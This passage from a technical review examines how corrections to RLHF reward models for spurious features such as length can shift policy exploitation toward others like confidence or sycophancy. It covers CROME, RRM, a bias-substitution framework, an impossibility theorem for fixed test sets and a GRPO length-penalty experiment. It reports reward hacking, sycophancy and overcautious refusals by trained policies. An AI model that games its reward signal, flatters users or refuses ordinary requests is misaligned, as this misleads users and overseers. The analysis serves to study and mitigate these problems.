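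The decoder's squared error on an answer is its semantic alignment score $s$, and a lower score means that the answer fits the prompt better. The score enters the reward model's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected answers and $k$ sets the strength. Suppose the reward model has a gap of 1 in favour of the chosen answer. If that answer also fits the prompt better and the second term is −1, the loss is 0.69, as if there were no gap, and training keeps widening it. If the chosen answer fits the prompt worse and the term is +1, the loss is only 0.13, and the comparison has little further influence.

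The decoder gave a lower error to the chosen answer than to a longer or more sycophantic rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. It gave a lower error to the chosen answer than to the rejected one in 48.7% of cases, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the signal is independent of human labels and their biases. But they explain why the method should work by assuming that chosen answers usually fit the prompt better than rejected ones, which was not true of these pairs.

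A 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 83.2% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 85.9% with RRM and 86.8% with the new loss. At 2 billion parameters, RRM scored higher than the new loss, 75.5% to 74.5%. The larger model also became nearly neutral on length when comparing longer and shorter rewrites of the same answer, with accuracy rising from 24.6% to 48.0% (50% is neutral). It scored an on-topic answer above one that drifted off topic 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%.

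Accuracy on safety fell at both sizes, by 1.5 and 4.2 points. The right answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, which fits the literal request worse than compliance does. The team switches the extra term off when the chosen answer fits much worse than the rejected one, but this only partly solves the problem. RRM, which also rewards staying on topic, lost 8.8 and 14.3 points on safety in the same experiments, although it had gained 5.4 points in its creators' own tests.

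Other methods also avoid naming a feature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes *WARM* as averaging the weights of several reward models that share a starting point but were trained with different settings. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) takes answers that fool the current reward model and adds them to its training data. It also notes that ensembles of reward models have slowed reward hacking but not prevented it.

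### Does teaching quality remove unnamed biases?

The argument for this approach, which Srivastava and colleagues develop most fully, has five steps:

1. The true reward of an answer depends only on the prompt and a few attributes, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. A language model can identify those attributes.
3. It can change one attribute at a time without changing spurious features, or else neutral pairs can cancel the unwanted changes.
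4. A reward model trained on the results can explain annotators' choices by the attributes, and no longer needs spurious features.
5. It will therefore ignore spurious features that nobody listed, even in answers unlike those it was trained on.

Quality depends on some set of attributes almost by definition. It is less certain that the set is small and the same for every reader, given how widely the three psychiatrists in the earlier example disagreed.

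A language model chooses the attributes, and its biases can affect the choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, found that the language models they tested as judges favoured sycophantic answers far more often than people did. If the model that writes the rubric includes warmth towards the user as a desirable attribute, its upgraded answers will contain more flattery and the labels will reward it. A language model that checks the rewrites is unlikely to reject them if it has the same bias.

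#### Why causal pairs are not enough

Srivastava and colleagues support the argument with a theorem. In an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious ones. The theorem assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't change any spurious feature. They explain in the appendix that real rewrites often change spurious features as well, which is why the method needs neutral pairs.

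Even perfect rewrites would not determine how much weight the reward model gives a spurious feature. Suppose the score is $aC + bS$, where $C$ is a causal attribute and $S$ a spurious feature. If a rewrite changes only $C$, the two scores differ by $a\,\Delta C$, so the pair helps to determine $a$ but contains no information about $b$. In the theorem, $b$ is zero because the fitting rule selects the smallest coefficients that fit the data. Bradley–Terry training has no such rule, and its data still include the original comparisons, which favour a positive $b$ if chosen answers have more of $S$ than rejected ones.

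The causal pairs can still help indirectly. As $a$ grows, the reward model gets more of the original comparisons right, and those comparisons then push $b$ up less. This works when $S$ was a proxy for a quality that the model had failed to detect, but not when annotators themselves favoured $S$. Causal pairs alone were also insufficient in the CROME experiments, where every version with neutral pairs had better average accuracy than the version without them.

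#### What the neutral pairs contain

Neutral pairs can only teach a reward model to ignore differences that occur in them. If no answer in the pool opens with a hedge, the ties won't discourage a preference about hedging. Agreement with the user is harder to cover, because two answers placed under an unrelated prompt neither agree nor disagree with anything the user said, so the pairs contain no variation in agreement.

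With CROME's ties, too, the reward model could apply its bias only to relevant answers, as in the RRM example. Srivastava and colleagues say the ties teach that an answer should earn credit for its bullet points only when it is on topic. A policy is likely to write only on-topic answers, so this rule still rewards its bullet points.

They tried two alternatives that keep the original prompt. One treats a paraphrase as tied with its original. The other rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style, then treats the rewrite and the chosen answer as tied. This second alternative gave the best results on reWordBench, 12.5% better than RRM. Ties under unrelated prompts gave the best results on RewardBench. Both alternatives rely on a rewriter to keep quality constant, and the team found that the content did not match perfectly.

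#### How closely the tests resemble the training

RRM and CausalRM both demonstrated robustness with the same planted phrase, a fixed string at the start of an answer, which is among the easiest artifacts to remove. reWordBench is a more independent test for CROME because it includes typos, added quotation marks and ciphers, none of which were in CROME's training. However, most of reWordBench's edits change both answers in the same way. Putting quotation marks around both answers, for example, tests whether their ranking is stable, but not whether the reward model scores an answer higher for being longer or more flattering. Language models wrote both reWordBench's paraphrases and CROME's rewrites, so CROME's success on the paraphrases may partly reflect training on similar text.

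The main results for all five methods also don't include a test of whether the reward model gives higher scores to responses that agree with a user who is wrong. Fein and colleagues' test, which adds a suggested answer to the prompt, would measure this.

Better scores on fixed pairs would not show what a policy learns to exploit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retrained a reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that penalised exploits a policy had already found. Its test accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy exploited it in mostly different ways.

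## How removing one bias can strengthen another

When Baldo and colleagues penalised the exploits that one policy had found, the next policy exploited the retrained reward model in mostly different ways. This can happen because retraining makes the reward model rely more on another feature. It can also happen when the reward model's reliance on that feature stays the same, but the policy's answers shift towards it because it was correlated with the feature that developers removed. Scoring fixed pairs of answers can reveal a change in the reward model, but a change in the policy alone appears only in the policy's outputs.

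### When the reward model learns another shortcut

A correction limits what the reward model can use, but the annotators' choices in the training data stay the same. If those choices favoured long answers, any feature that accompanies length still helps to predict them. Suppose the choices depend on quality, with an extra weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on lists. Length and lists have a correlation of 0.6, neither correlates with quality, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. A model that can use all the features learns the weight of 0.5 for lists. A model that cannot use length learns

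$$0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.1,$$

because lists now also stand in for length. (The calculation is exact for linear regression and approximate for the Bradley–Terry loss.) An evaluator could find this change by adding a list to otherwise identical answers and comparing the effect on the score before and after the correction.

Some designs, such as ODIN, should be less prone to this problem. ODIN trains a length head alongside the quality head and discards it after training. Because the length head can account for the choices that depended on length, the quality head should be less likely to use lists as a substitute for length. Nobody has tested this prediction on ODIN, as the ODIN paper measured no spurious feature except length.

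The best-known precedent comes from image classification. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) is named after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. It introduces UrbanCars, a benchmark in which a classifier has to identify a car's body type. Two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car, also predict the body type in training. According to the paper's supplement, the 8,000 training images contain equal numbers of each body type, so only the shortcuts are unbalanced.

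Methods that removed one of two shortcuts made classifiers rely more on the other, and the same pattern appeared on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Lamparth and colleagues note that, in those results, the accuracy gap for the remaining shortcut was larger than with ordinary training, while the gap for images with neither shortcut was smaller. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to rely on unknown ones, and that tests for the known shortcuts do not detect this.

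#### A wider gap without greater reliance

The gap can widen even if the model does not rely more on the remaining shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier that adds up evidence from the real feature and several shortcuts. The classifier is right when the real feature and the shortcuts that agree with it outweigh the shortcuts that point the other way. Removing a shortcut takes away its support in the cases where it pointed to the right answer.

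The same arithmetic applies to a reward model that compares a better answer with a worse one. Suppose it gives an answer 1 point for higher quality, 1.5 for being longer and 1.2 for being more confident. The table shows the better answer's lead, which is its score minus the worse answer's score.

| Features on the better answer's side | Lead with length counted | Lead with length removed |
|---|---|---|
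| Length and confidence | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Confidence only | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Length only | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Neither | −1.7 | −0.2 |

Before the correction, the reward model picked a more confident wrong answer only if it was also longer. After the correction, it picks the more confident wrong answer regardless of length. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the correction had strengthened a bias towards confidence, but the weight on confidence is 1.2 in both columns. Editing an answer's tone and measuring the change in score would show that the model relies on confidence as much as before.

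The worst case still improves, from −1.7 to −0.2. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as developers remove more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups can fall. This fits the UrbanCars results, where the classifiers improved on images with neither shortcut. In simulations, the direction of the change in accuracy matched the theory in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Deep networks trained on images also showed the predicted pattern.

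Alavi's model assumes that the shortcuts are independent once the correct label is known. Under this assumption, the growth in weight seen in the example of length and lists cannot occur. Real surface features are usually correlated, so a retrained reward model could lose the accidental support of one feature and also give more weight to another.

#### Errors in the edited examples

Alavi also considers edits that are meant to change only a shortcut but sometimes change the real feature too. If the label stays the same, training on such an edit makes the model rely less on the real feature. Suppose the real feature agrees with the label in 95% of the training data, and the only shortcut the edits don't cover agrees with it in 90%. If 5.6% of the accepted edits are faulty, the real feature's agreement also falls to 90%. Above that rate, the model relies more on the shortcut and is wrong whenever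 the shortcut and the real feature disagree. If the edits covered this shortcut too, the model would still rely on the real feature as long as fewer than 50% of the accepted edits were faulty.

Alavi's result implies that, in methods such as CROME, errors in checking the rewrites can make the reward model rely more on spurious features that the rewrites don't change. The size of this effect in a real reward model is unknown.

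The closest case from reward modelling is the length correction by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, which in effect taught their model to prefer short refusals to full answers on harmless prompts. Lamparth and colleagues consider two explanations, both consistent with the published measurements. The correction may have removed useful information that came with length, or the reward model may have begun to favour refusals as such.

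### When only the policy changes

A policy can shift towards an off-target feature even if the reward model's weight on that feature doesn't change. Lamparth and colleagues show this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each answer has three numerical features, which are length, expressed confidence and quality. Across the reference policy's answers, these features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation matrix is $\Sigma$. True reward is quality alone, so length and confidence are spurious. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of the three features, with weights $c$.

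The optimum of the penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, which here gives

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\, y^\top\Sigma^{-1}y + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,c^\top y\right).$$

Completing the square shows that this is again a normal distribution with the same correlations, but its mean moves from 0 to $\Sigma c/\beta$. Each feature's average therefore depends on its own weight and on the weights of all the features it correlates with.

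Take weights of 1 on length, 0.5 on confidence and 1 on quality, and set $\beta=1$. Length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence, so the longer answers tend to be less confident, and a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With the original reward model, average confidence is

$$(-0.6)(1) + (1)(0.5) + (0)(1) = -0.1.$$

Now remove length from the score by setting its weight to zero:

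| Average in policy outputs | Original reward model | Length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | 0 |
| Confidence | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Removing length from the score raises average confidence by 0.6 standard deviations, although the weight on confidence stays at 0.5. The original reward model favoured long answers, which tend to be less confident in this example, so its preference for length cancelled out the reward for confidence. Without that preference, the reward for confidence takes full effect. Quality falls because longer answers were also somewhat better.

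If $a$ is the removed weight on length and $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence, the drift in confidence is $-\rho a/\beta$, which does not depend on the weight on confidence. If that weight were zero, removing length would still raise average confidence by 0.6, from −0.6 to 0, but this would only bring it back to the reference policy's average. With a weight of 0.5, the policy ends up more confident than the reference policy.

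The rise in exclamation marks after the length corrections to GRM, described earlier, may be an example of this process.

The model explains the direction of a drift better than its size. The drift is inversely proportional to $\beta$, so at the value of 0.02 that Lamparth and colleagues use in training, the formula gives a rise in confidence of 30 standard deviations, but a real policy cannot produce answers that confident.

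#### How much of the loss comes from a weaker score

Removing length also shrinks the overall spread of the scores. In the example, their standard deviation over the reference policy's answers falls from 1.5 to 1.12. With $\beta$ fixed, the policy stays closer to the reference policy, and the KL divergence between the two falls from 1.125 to 0.625.

If the developers multiply the corrected scores by 1.34 to restore the original spread, the KL divergence returns to 1.125 and average quality rises to 1.34, slightly above the original 1.3. Average confidence rises further, to 0.67. Weaker optimisation therefore explains the fall in quality but not the rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues define a rescaled correction for this reason, and note that the same reward model can lead to different outcomes with and without rescaling.

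### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward model and one against the corrected one. They ask whether true reward changed and whether the average of any off-target spurious feature changed. Their classification has six cells:

| True reward | No off-target spurious feature drifts | At least one drifts |
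|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect on either measure | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Without rescaling, the example is harmful bias substitution, because confidence drifts and quality falls. With rescaling, it is contaminated success. The outcome also depends on the correlations. If length had a correlation of −0.3 with quality, removing it would raise average quality from 0.7 to 1.0, and the result would again be contaminated success. If length were uncorrelated with confidence but still had a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the result would be overcorrection.

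Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would improve true reward. Or the feature may be correlated with something valuable, so any reduction in its influence does some harm. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only a fraction of the correction to tell these cases apart. In the example, removing a fraction $f$ of the weight on length at a fixed $\beta$ gives an average quality of $1.3-0.3f$, so no partial correction helps.

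The team checked these formulas by fitting reward models to 100,000 simulated comparisons, with 50 repetitions for each of eight settings. The simulated annotators' preference for length was curved, with a squared term. The results matched the predictions in every setting.

The curve makes the correction depend on the answers used to estimate it. When those answers had the same average length as the reference policy's, the estimated reliance on length was 1.0, and subtracting it caused harmful bias substitution. When they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the estimate was −1.4, so subtracting it increased the reward for length and led to contaminated success. The reward model, the reference policy and the true reward were the same in both cases.

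All these labels describe the outputs of two policies. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed test set are not always enough to distinguish the outcomes. The next section explains this result.

### The direction of a drift

In the table, any change in an off-target feature counts as drift, whether the feature rises or falls. So a correction that reduces a second bias along with the first counts as contaminated, and as bias substitution if true reward does not improve.

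In Lamparth and colleagues' own simulation of harmful bias substitution, the reward model favours two positively correlated spurious features. Removing the bias towards the first lowers the average of the second from 0.43 to 0.28, closer to the reference policy's average of 0. The outcome meets the definition, but it would be misleading to say that the correction "redirected" optimisation towards the second feature, because the policy exploits that feature less than before.

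A more basic difficulty is that a drift in a spurious feature cannot, by definition, reduce true reward by itself. In the linear model, quality falls by 0.3 whether or not confidence drifts, because the loss depends only on the correlation between length and quality. The same loss is called overcorrection if confidence does not change and harmful bias substitution if it drifts. The term "harmful bias substitution" therefore means that the drift and the loss occurred together, without implying that one caused the other.

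Every drift is still worth recording, because any practical measure of true reward is incomplete. A test of factual accuracy, for example, would miss the harm that an overconfident answer does to someone who relies on it. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that developers correct reward models repeatedly, so a bias that one correction introduces may be the target of the next. A drift toward less confidence can also be harmful, because readers may disregard correct information if answers express less confidence than their accuracy justifies.

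In finite samples, the team counts a drift only if it exceeds a margin of error. They do not adjust for testing many features, and they accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real drifts. With ten independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing a long panel of features will therefore often lead the team to classify a clean result as contaminated by chance.

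Reporting the sign of each drift and the feature's average under the reference policy would resolve much of the ambiguity. Readers could then tell whether a policy moved further from its starting point on a feature or back towards it.

### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues tested for bias substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, using prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting.

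There was reason to expect a change in confidence, because Skywork-Llama-8B already penalises hedging and a length penalty adds to that. At the higher setting, a 12-token hedge lowers the score by about one point.

To measure confidence, the team asked each policy 1,000 factual, free-form questions from TriviaQA. The policy had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer matched the reference. The team also measured accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and how often a policy abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

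| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
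| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Abandons a correct answer | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The fourth measure is the chance that a policy's stated confidence is higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

The penalty shortened answers as intended. With an 8-point penalty, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than without a penalty, and stated confidence was 4 points higher. Lamparth and colleagues report that both changes were significant, as was the decline in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With a 4-point penalty, the changes were smaller and at or near the limit of significance. The 8-point run is harmful bias substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is the true reward, but would be neutral bias substitution if the true reward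 were MMLU accuracy.

The policies became more overconfident mainly because they were wrong more often. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the 8-point penalty. About four fifths of that increase comes from lower accuracy and one fifth from higher stated confidence. The paper describes optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, which fits only the rise in stated confidence.

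Sycophancy did not clearly change. The rate at which policies abandoned correct answers rose at 4 points and fell again at 8. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the rate was already too high before training to rise much, but a rate of 65% could still rise considerably.

The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one training dataset. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, so the policies without a penalty could not produce very long answers. The penalty may have a different effect on a policy that does. The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at 8 points runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would be about three percentage points either way, so most of this uncertainty comes from differences between the four training runs.

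In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers applied a similar length penalty in PPO to three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found a different side effect. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, which the researchers attributed to overcautious refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but did not measure how often policies trained without the penalty refused.

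### Explanations for the lost accuracy

The experiment rules out two explanations for the loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning alone did not cause it, because accuracy was unchanged after training without a penalty. The penalty also did more than weaken the optimisation, which is all that removing length does in the linear model. A policy that stayed closer to its starting point should have kept its original accuracy of 0.56, but the penalised policies fell well below that.

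The unchanged MMLU results are weaker evidence against a general loss of ability, because MMLU questions only require choosing one of four options. A policy could get worse at recalling a name or giving a complete answer and still recognise the right option.

Brevity may have caused the loss. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, an answer 50 tokens longer than another scores 4 points lower for its length, which can outweigh a real difference in quality. A policy trained this way might omit necessary detail or answer before working the question out. The loss would then come from overcorrecting for length, and the rise in confidence would be a separate side effect.

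More frequent abstention is another possible explanation. Lamparth and colleagues did not count how often the penalised policies declined to answer, but they consider a rise unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with a reference answer instead of using the reward model's measure of quality. But such a grader would mark an abstention as wrong, so more abstentions would still lower accuracy. The confidence figures are better evidence against this explanation. A policy that declines to answer would probably also state a low probability, so more abstentions would lower average confidence and make confidence a better guide to accuracy. Instead, average confidence rose and became a worse guide to accuracy.

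The substitution account can explain the loss only if rewarding confident answers made the policy less accurate. That could happen if training discouraged the policy from considering alternatives or correcting itself, since both take up tokens and sound uncertain. The team did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident of the policy's own answers. They propose regressing its scores on stated confidence within each prompt, with length held constant. A positive result would show that the reward model favors confidence, but not that this lowered accuracy. A more direct test would be to repeat the 8-point run with an added penalty on confident wording. If accuracy recovered while answers stayed short, the pursuit of confidence probably caused the loss. Otherwise, brevity would be the better explanation.

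### Length and sycophancy

The linear model predicts that removing a reward for length will increase sycophancy if shorter answers tend to be more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this association in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so an answer that sided with the poster was probably sycophantic.

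The data include two measures of sycophancy. In one, a language model judged whether the full answer endorsed the poster's behaviour. In the other, the model that wrote the answer gave a separate one-word verdict on whether the poster was at fault. The table shows how much longer or shorter the sycophantic answers were, after controlling for the model and the post.

| Measure of sycophancy | Share of answers | Difference in length (characters) | 95% confidence interval |
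|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer endorses the poster | 38.7% | −124.5 | −140.0 to −108.9 |
| Separate verdict clears the poster | 44.4% | −15.0 | −30.3 to 0.3 |

Endorsing answers were about 20 words shorter, perhaps because agreement takes less explanation than criticism. The separate verdict was not reliably associated with length. The endorsement label and the verdict agreed on only 72.1% of the answers, and only the endorsement label describes the text whose length the team measured.

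Endorsing answers were shorter on average for six of the eight models, so the association was not universal. The public dataset did not document which value of the endorsement label meant endorsement, so Lamparth and colleagues inferred it from the data. If they inferred it wrongly, the result would have the opposite sign. Their conference abstract describes a coupling whose direction reverses when human and language-model judges disagree. The full paper reports no such reversal, and neither of its labels is a human annotation.

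The linear model needs the correlation between length and sycophancy across many answers by one policy to the same prompt. These figures do not measure that correlation, because the dataset has only one answer per model for each post. After the controls, the remaining variation comes from how different models respond to particular posts, and a single policy's answers might vary differently.

Other studies that Lamparth and colleagues cite conflict on whether sycophancy rises or falls with answer length. In one, training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their average answers from 877 to 734 characters. In another, policies that learned to exploit a reward model's preference for verbosity also became more sycophantic, and vice versa, which suggests that a length penalty could reduce sycophancy. The penalty's effect may therefore depend on whether a policy flatters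 users with brief agreement or with long, elaborate praise.

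## What scores on fixed test sets can and cannot show

The effect of correcting a reward model depends on the policy that developers train against it. But developers mostly test the corrected model on prompts and answers collected in advance, without regard to that policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests cannot always distinguish a successful correction from a failed one. Other studies have found that test scores predict the quality of the trained policy to some extent.

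### An impossibility theorem

Suppose four teams use the same corrected reward model, with the same test-set scores, to train four different starting models. Each team could get a different result: the correction could work cleanly, work with a side effect, cause bias substitution, or overcorrect. The teams cannot determine from the test set which result they have.

To state this formally, write $r$ for the original reward model, $r' = M(r)$ for the corrected one, $R$ for the true reward, $\Phi$ for the list of features and $\mu$ for the distribution of prompts and answers in the fixed test set. A test-set score is any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of $(r, r', R, \Phi)$ under $\mu$. The theorem says that for every $\beta > 0$ there are four reference policies for which, with all of these objects and the choice of spurious features unchanged,

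1. every test-set score has the same value in all four cases, and
2. the outcomes are successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, respectively.

The definition covers ranking accuracy, accuracy broken down by style, correlations between score and length, regression estimates of reliance, and formal distances between reward functions, some of which guarantee a limit on how much a policy can lose. That limit is the same in all four cases, although true reward rises in two and falls in two. The theorem still applies if the test set is made richer, for example by adding sycophancy questions to a length benchmark or by asking the reward model to choose among four answers instead of two. It applies even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the test set, because $R$ is among the inputs.

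### Four policies and two correlations

The proof uses the linear model from the previous section, with weights of 1 on length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. In the test set, the three features are independent. The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality.

The four reference policies differ in two correlations. One is between length and confidence, $\rho_{LC}$, and the other is between length and quality, $\rho_{LQ}$. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated throughout. The optimal policy's averages follow from the same formula as before, and the correction changes them by

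$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}.$$

Confidence drift depends on whether the first correlation is zero, and whether quality rises or falls depends on the sign of the second. The table gives the averages before and after the correction for $\beta = 1$. The third row uses 0.2 as an example of the length–quality correlation, but the proof allows any small positive value.

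| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Average confidence | Average quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The correction raises the correlation between the score and true reward on the test set from $1/\sqrt{3}$ to $1/\sqrt{2}$. For normally distributed features, this raises ranking accuracy from 69.6% to 75%. All four teams would see this improvement, but two of them would then train a worse policy.

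Average confidence falls in the second and third rows, which still counts as drift. The proof does not depend on the direction of the change. If the length–confidence correlation in those rows were −0.5, average confidence would rise from 0.5 to 1.0.

### How much the theorem proves

The first half of the theorem is almost immediate. The test set contains nothing about the reference policy, so changing that policy cannot change any score computed from the test set. The second half has more content, because it shows that changing the reference policy alone can produce all four outcomes.

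This result shows that test scores can mislead developers, but it does not show how often they do in practice. The four reference policies may differ from one another more than real policies do, since longer answers tend to be worse in the first and better in the last. Still, it is realistic for the direction of such a correlation to vary somewhat between policies. In the Reddit data from the previous section, answers that endorsed the poster were shorter for six language models but not for the other two.

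The model may also make clean outcomes look rarer than they are, because successful mitigation and overcorrection both require a correlation of exactly zero between length and confidence, while contaminated success and harmful bias substitution occur over wide ranges of values. Few pairs of real features are exactly uncorrelated, so almost any correction would cause some drift, even if only slight. The theorem does not show whether the drift is large enough to matter.

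The theorem would not limit an evaluator who also examined the reference policy. In the example, the evaluator could use a sample of its answers, with their features and true reward, to work out both correlations and therefore predict the outcome before any training. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the test set differing from the reference policy's answers. If the two match, an evaluator who knows $\beta$ can estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each answer by $e^{r'(x,y)/\beta}$ and normalising within each prompt.

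This estimate quickly becomes unreliable as optimisation gets stronger. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $N$ reweighted answers give an estimate roughly as precise as $N e^{-(s/\beta)^2}$ answers sampled from the optimal policy. For 10,000 reweighted answers, that is about 3,700 when $s/\beta = 1$ and about one when $s/\beta = 3$. The GRPO experiment used $\beta = 0.02$, so a standard deviation of 0.06 points is enough to make $s/\beta = 3$. The optimal policy then mostly writes answers that the reference policy almost never writes and that no one has labelled.

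Ranking measures also do not detect changes in the scale of the scores, which affect the policy trained under the penalised objective. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the test-set scores before and after the correction.

### Policy outputs are enough, given the true reward

The companion theorem is that an evaluator can always identify the outcome from the outputs of two policies, one optimised against the original reward model and one against the corrected one. The evaluator computes the change in average true reward and in the average of each off-target spurious feature, then looks up the outcome in the table from the previous section.

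The theorem is close to true by definition. The outcomes are defined by exactly these changes, so a procedure that reads the outcomes from the changes cannot give a wrong label. The proof only has to check that the averages exist and that no case falls under two labels. The theorem is useful mainly because it states what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues do not claim that everything in it is needed, and any other information that determined the same averages would also work.

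The procedure also requires the list of spurious features and the true reward, which developers usually cannot observe. The outcome can depend on which measure stands in for true reward, as it did in the GRPO experiment, so an evaluator who has policy outputs but measures quality poorly can still reach the wrong conclusion.

Common evaluations of trained policies, such as AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, provide part of what the theorem requires. They compare answers that policies write, so they give some indication of whether true reward has changed. But a win rate does not show which features of the answers changed, so it cannot distinguish a clean success from a contaminated one.

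If neither true reward nor any listed feature changes, the KL divergence between the two policies shows whether the correction affected the policy at all. A positive value means that the policy changed in some way that the evaluator did not measure.

#### Direct preference optimisation

The companion theorem applies unchanged to DPO because it involves only the two policies, not how the developers produced them. This matters for DPO variants that discourage length by changing the loss or the preference data, since they have no separate reward model to test.

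The impossibility theorem also applies to corrections of DPO's implicit reward, but only for test scores that ignore the free constant in each prompt's scores. These include ranking accuracy and every other measure that compares answers to the same prompt. The restriction is needed because the implicit reward contains the reference policy's probabilities, so its average on the test set can differ between the four cases. In the example above, the averages before the correction are −1.0, −1.5, −2.2 and −2.0, which would identify the reference policy. These differences come entirely from the free constant.

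### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

A fixed test set can also mislead when the evaluator computes the wrong statistic. The most common check on a length correction is the correlation between score and length across all answers in the set, but best-of-N selection and GRPO depend on the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

Suppose one prompt asks for a definition and has answers of 100 and 200 words, while another asks for an essay and has answers of 300 and 400 words. The reward model ignores length but happens to give higher scores on the essay prompt:

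| Prompt | Words | Original score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Definition | 200 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Essay | 300 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Essay | 400 | 3 | −0.2 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between score and length is 0.89, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to zero. But the reward model had no length bias before this correction, and now the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.8 points less than the shorter one, so best-of-N selection will always choose the shorter answer.

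The reason is that the pooled covariance has two parts. With $\phi$ for length,

$$\text{Cov}(\phi, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(\phi, r \mid x)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big).$$

The first part is the average relationship within prompts, which is zero in the example. The second is the relationship between the average length and average score of each prompt's answers, which does not affect which answer to a given prompt wins. A correction fitted to the pooled data removes the sum of the two parts, but by changing the scores within prompts.

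The effect can also go the other way. If harder mathematics problems have longer solutions and lower scores, the fitted line slopes down. Subtracting it then raises the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter solutions to the same problem.

Lamparth and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the features before estimating reliance. This has the same effect as the separate intercept for each prompt in the regression described earlier. They also suggest computing reliance both within prompts and pooled across them. If the pooled figure is large and the within-prompt figure is small, the apparent bias comes mostly from differences between prompts, and a correction based on the pooled figure is likely to do harm.

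### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Of the two length corrections described earlier, Huang and colleagues' calibration pools answers to different prompts, while Fein and colleagues built their probe from long and short answers to the same prompts.

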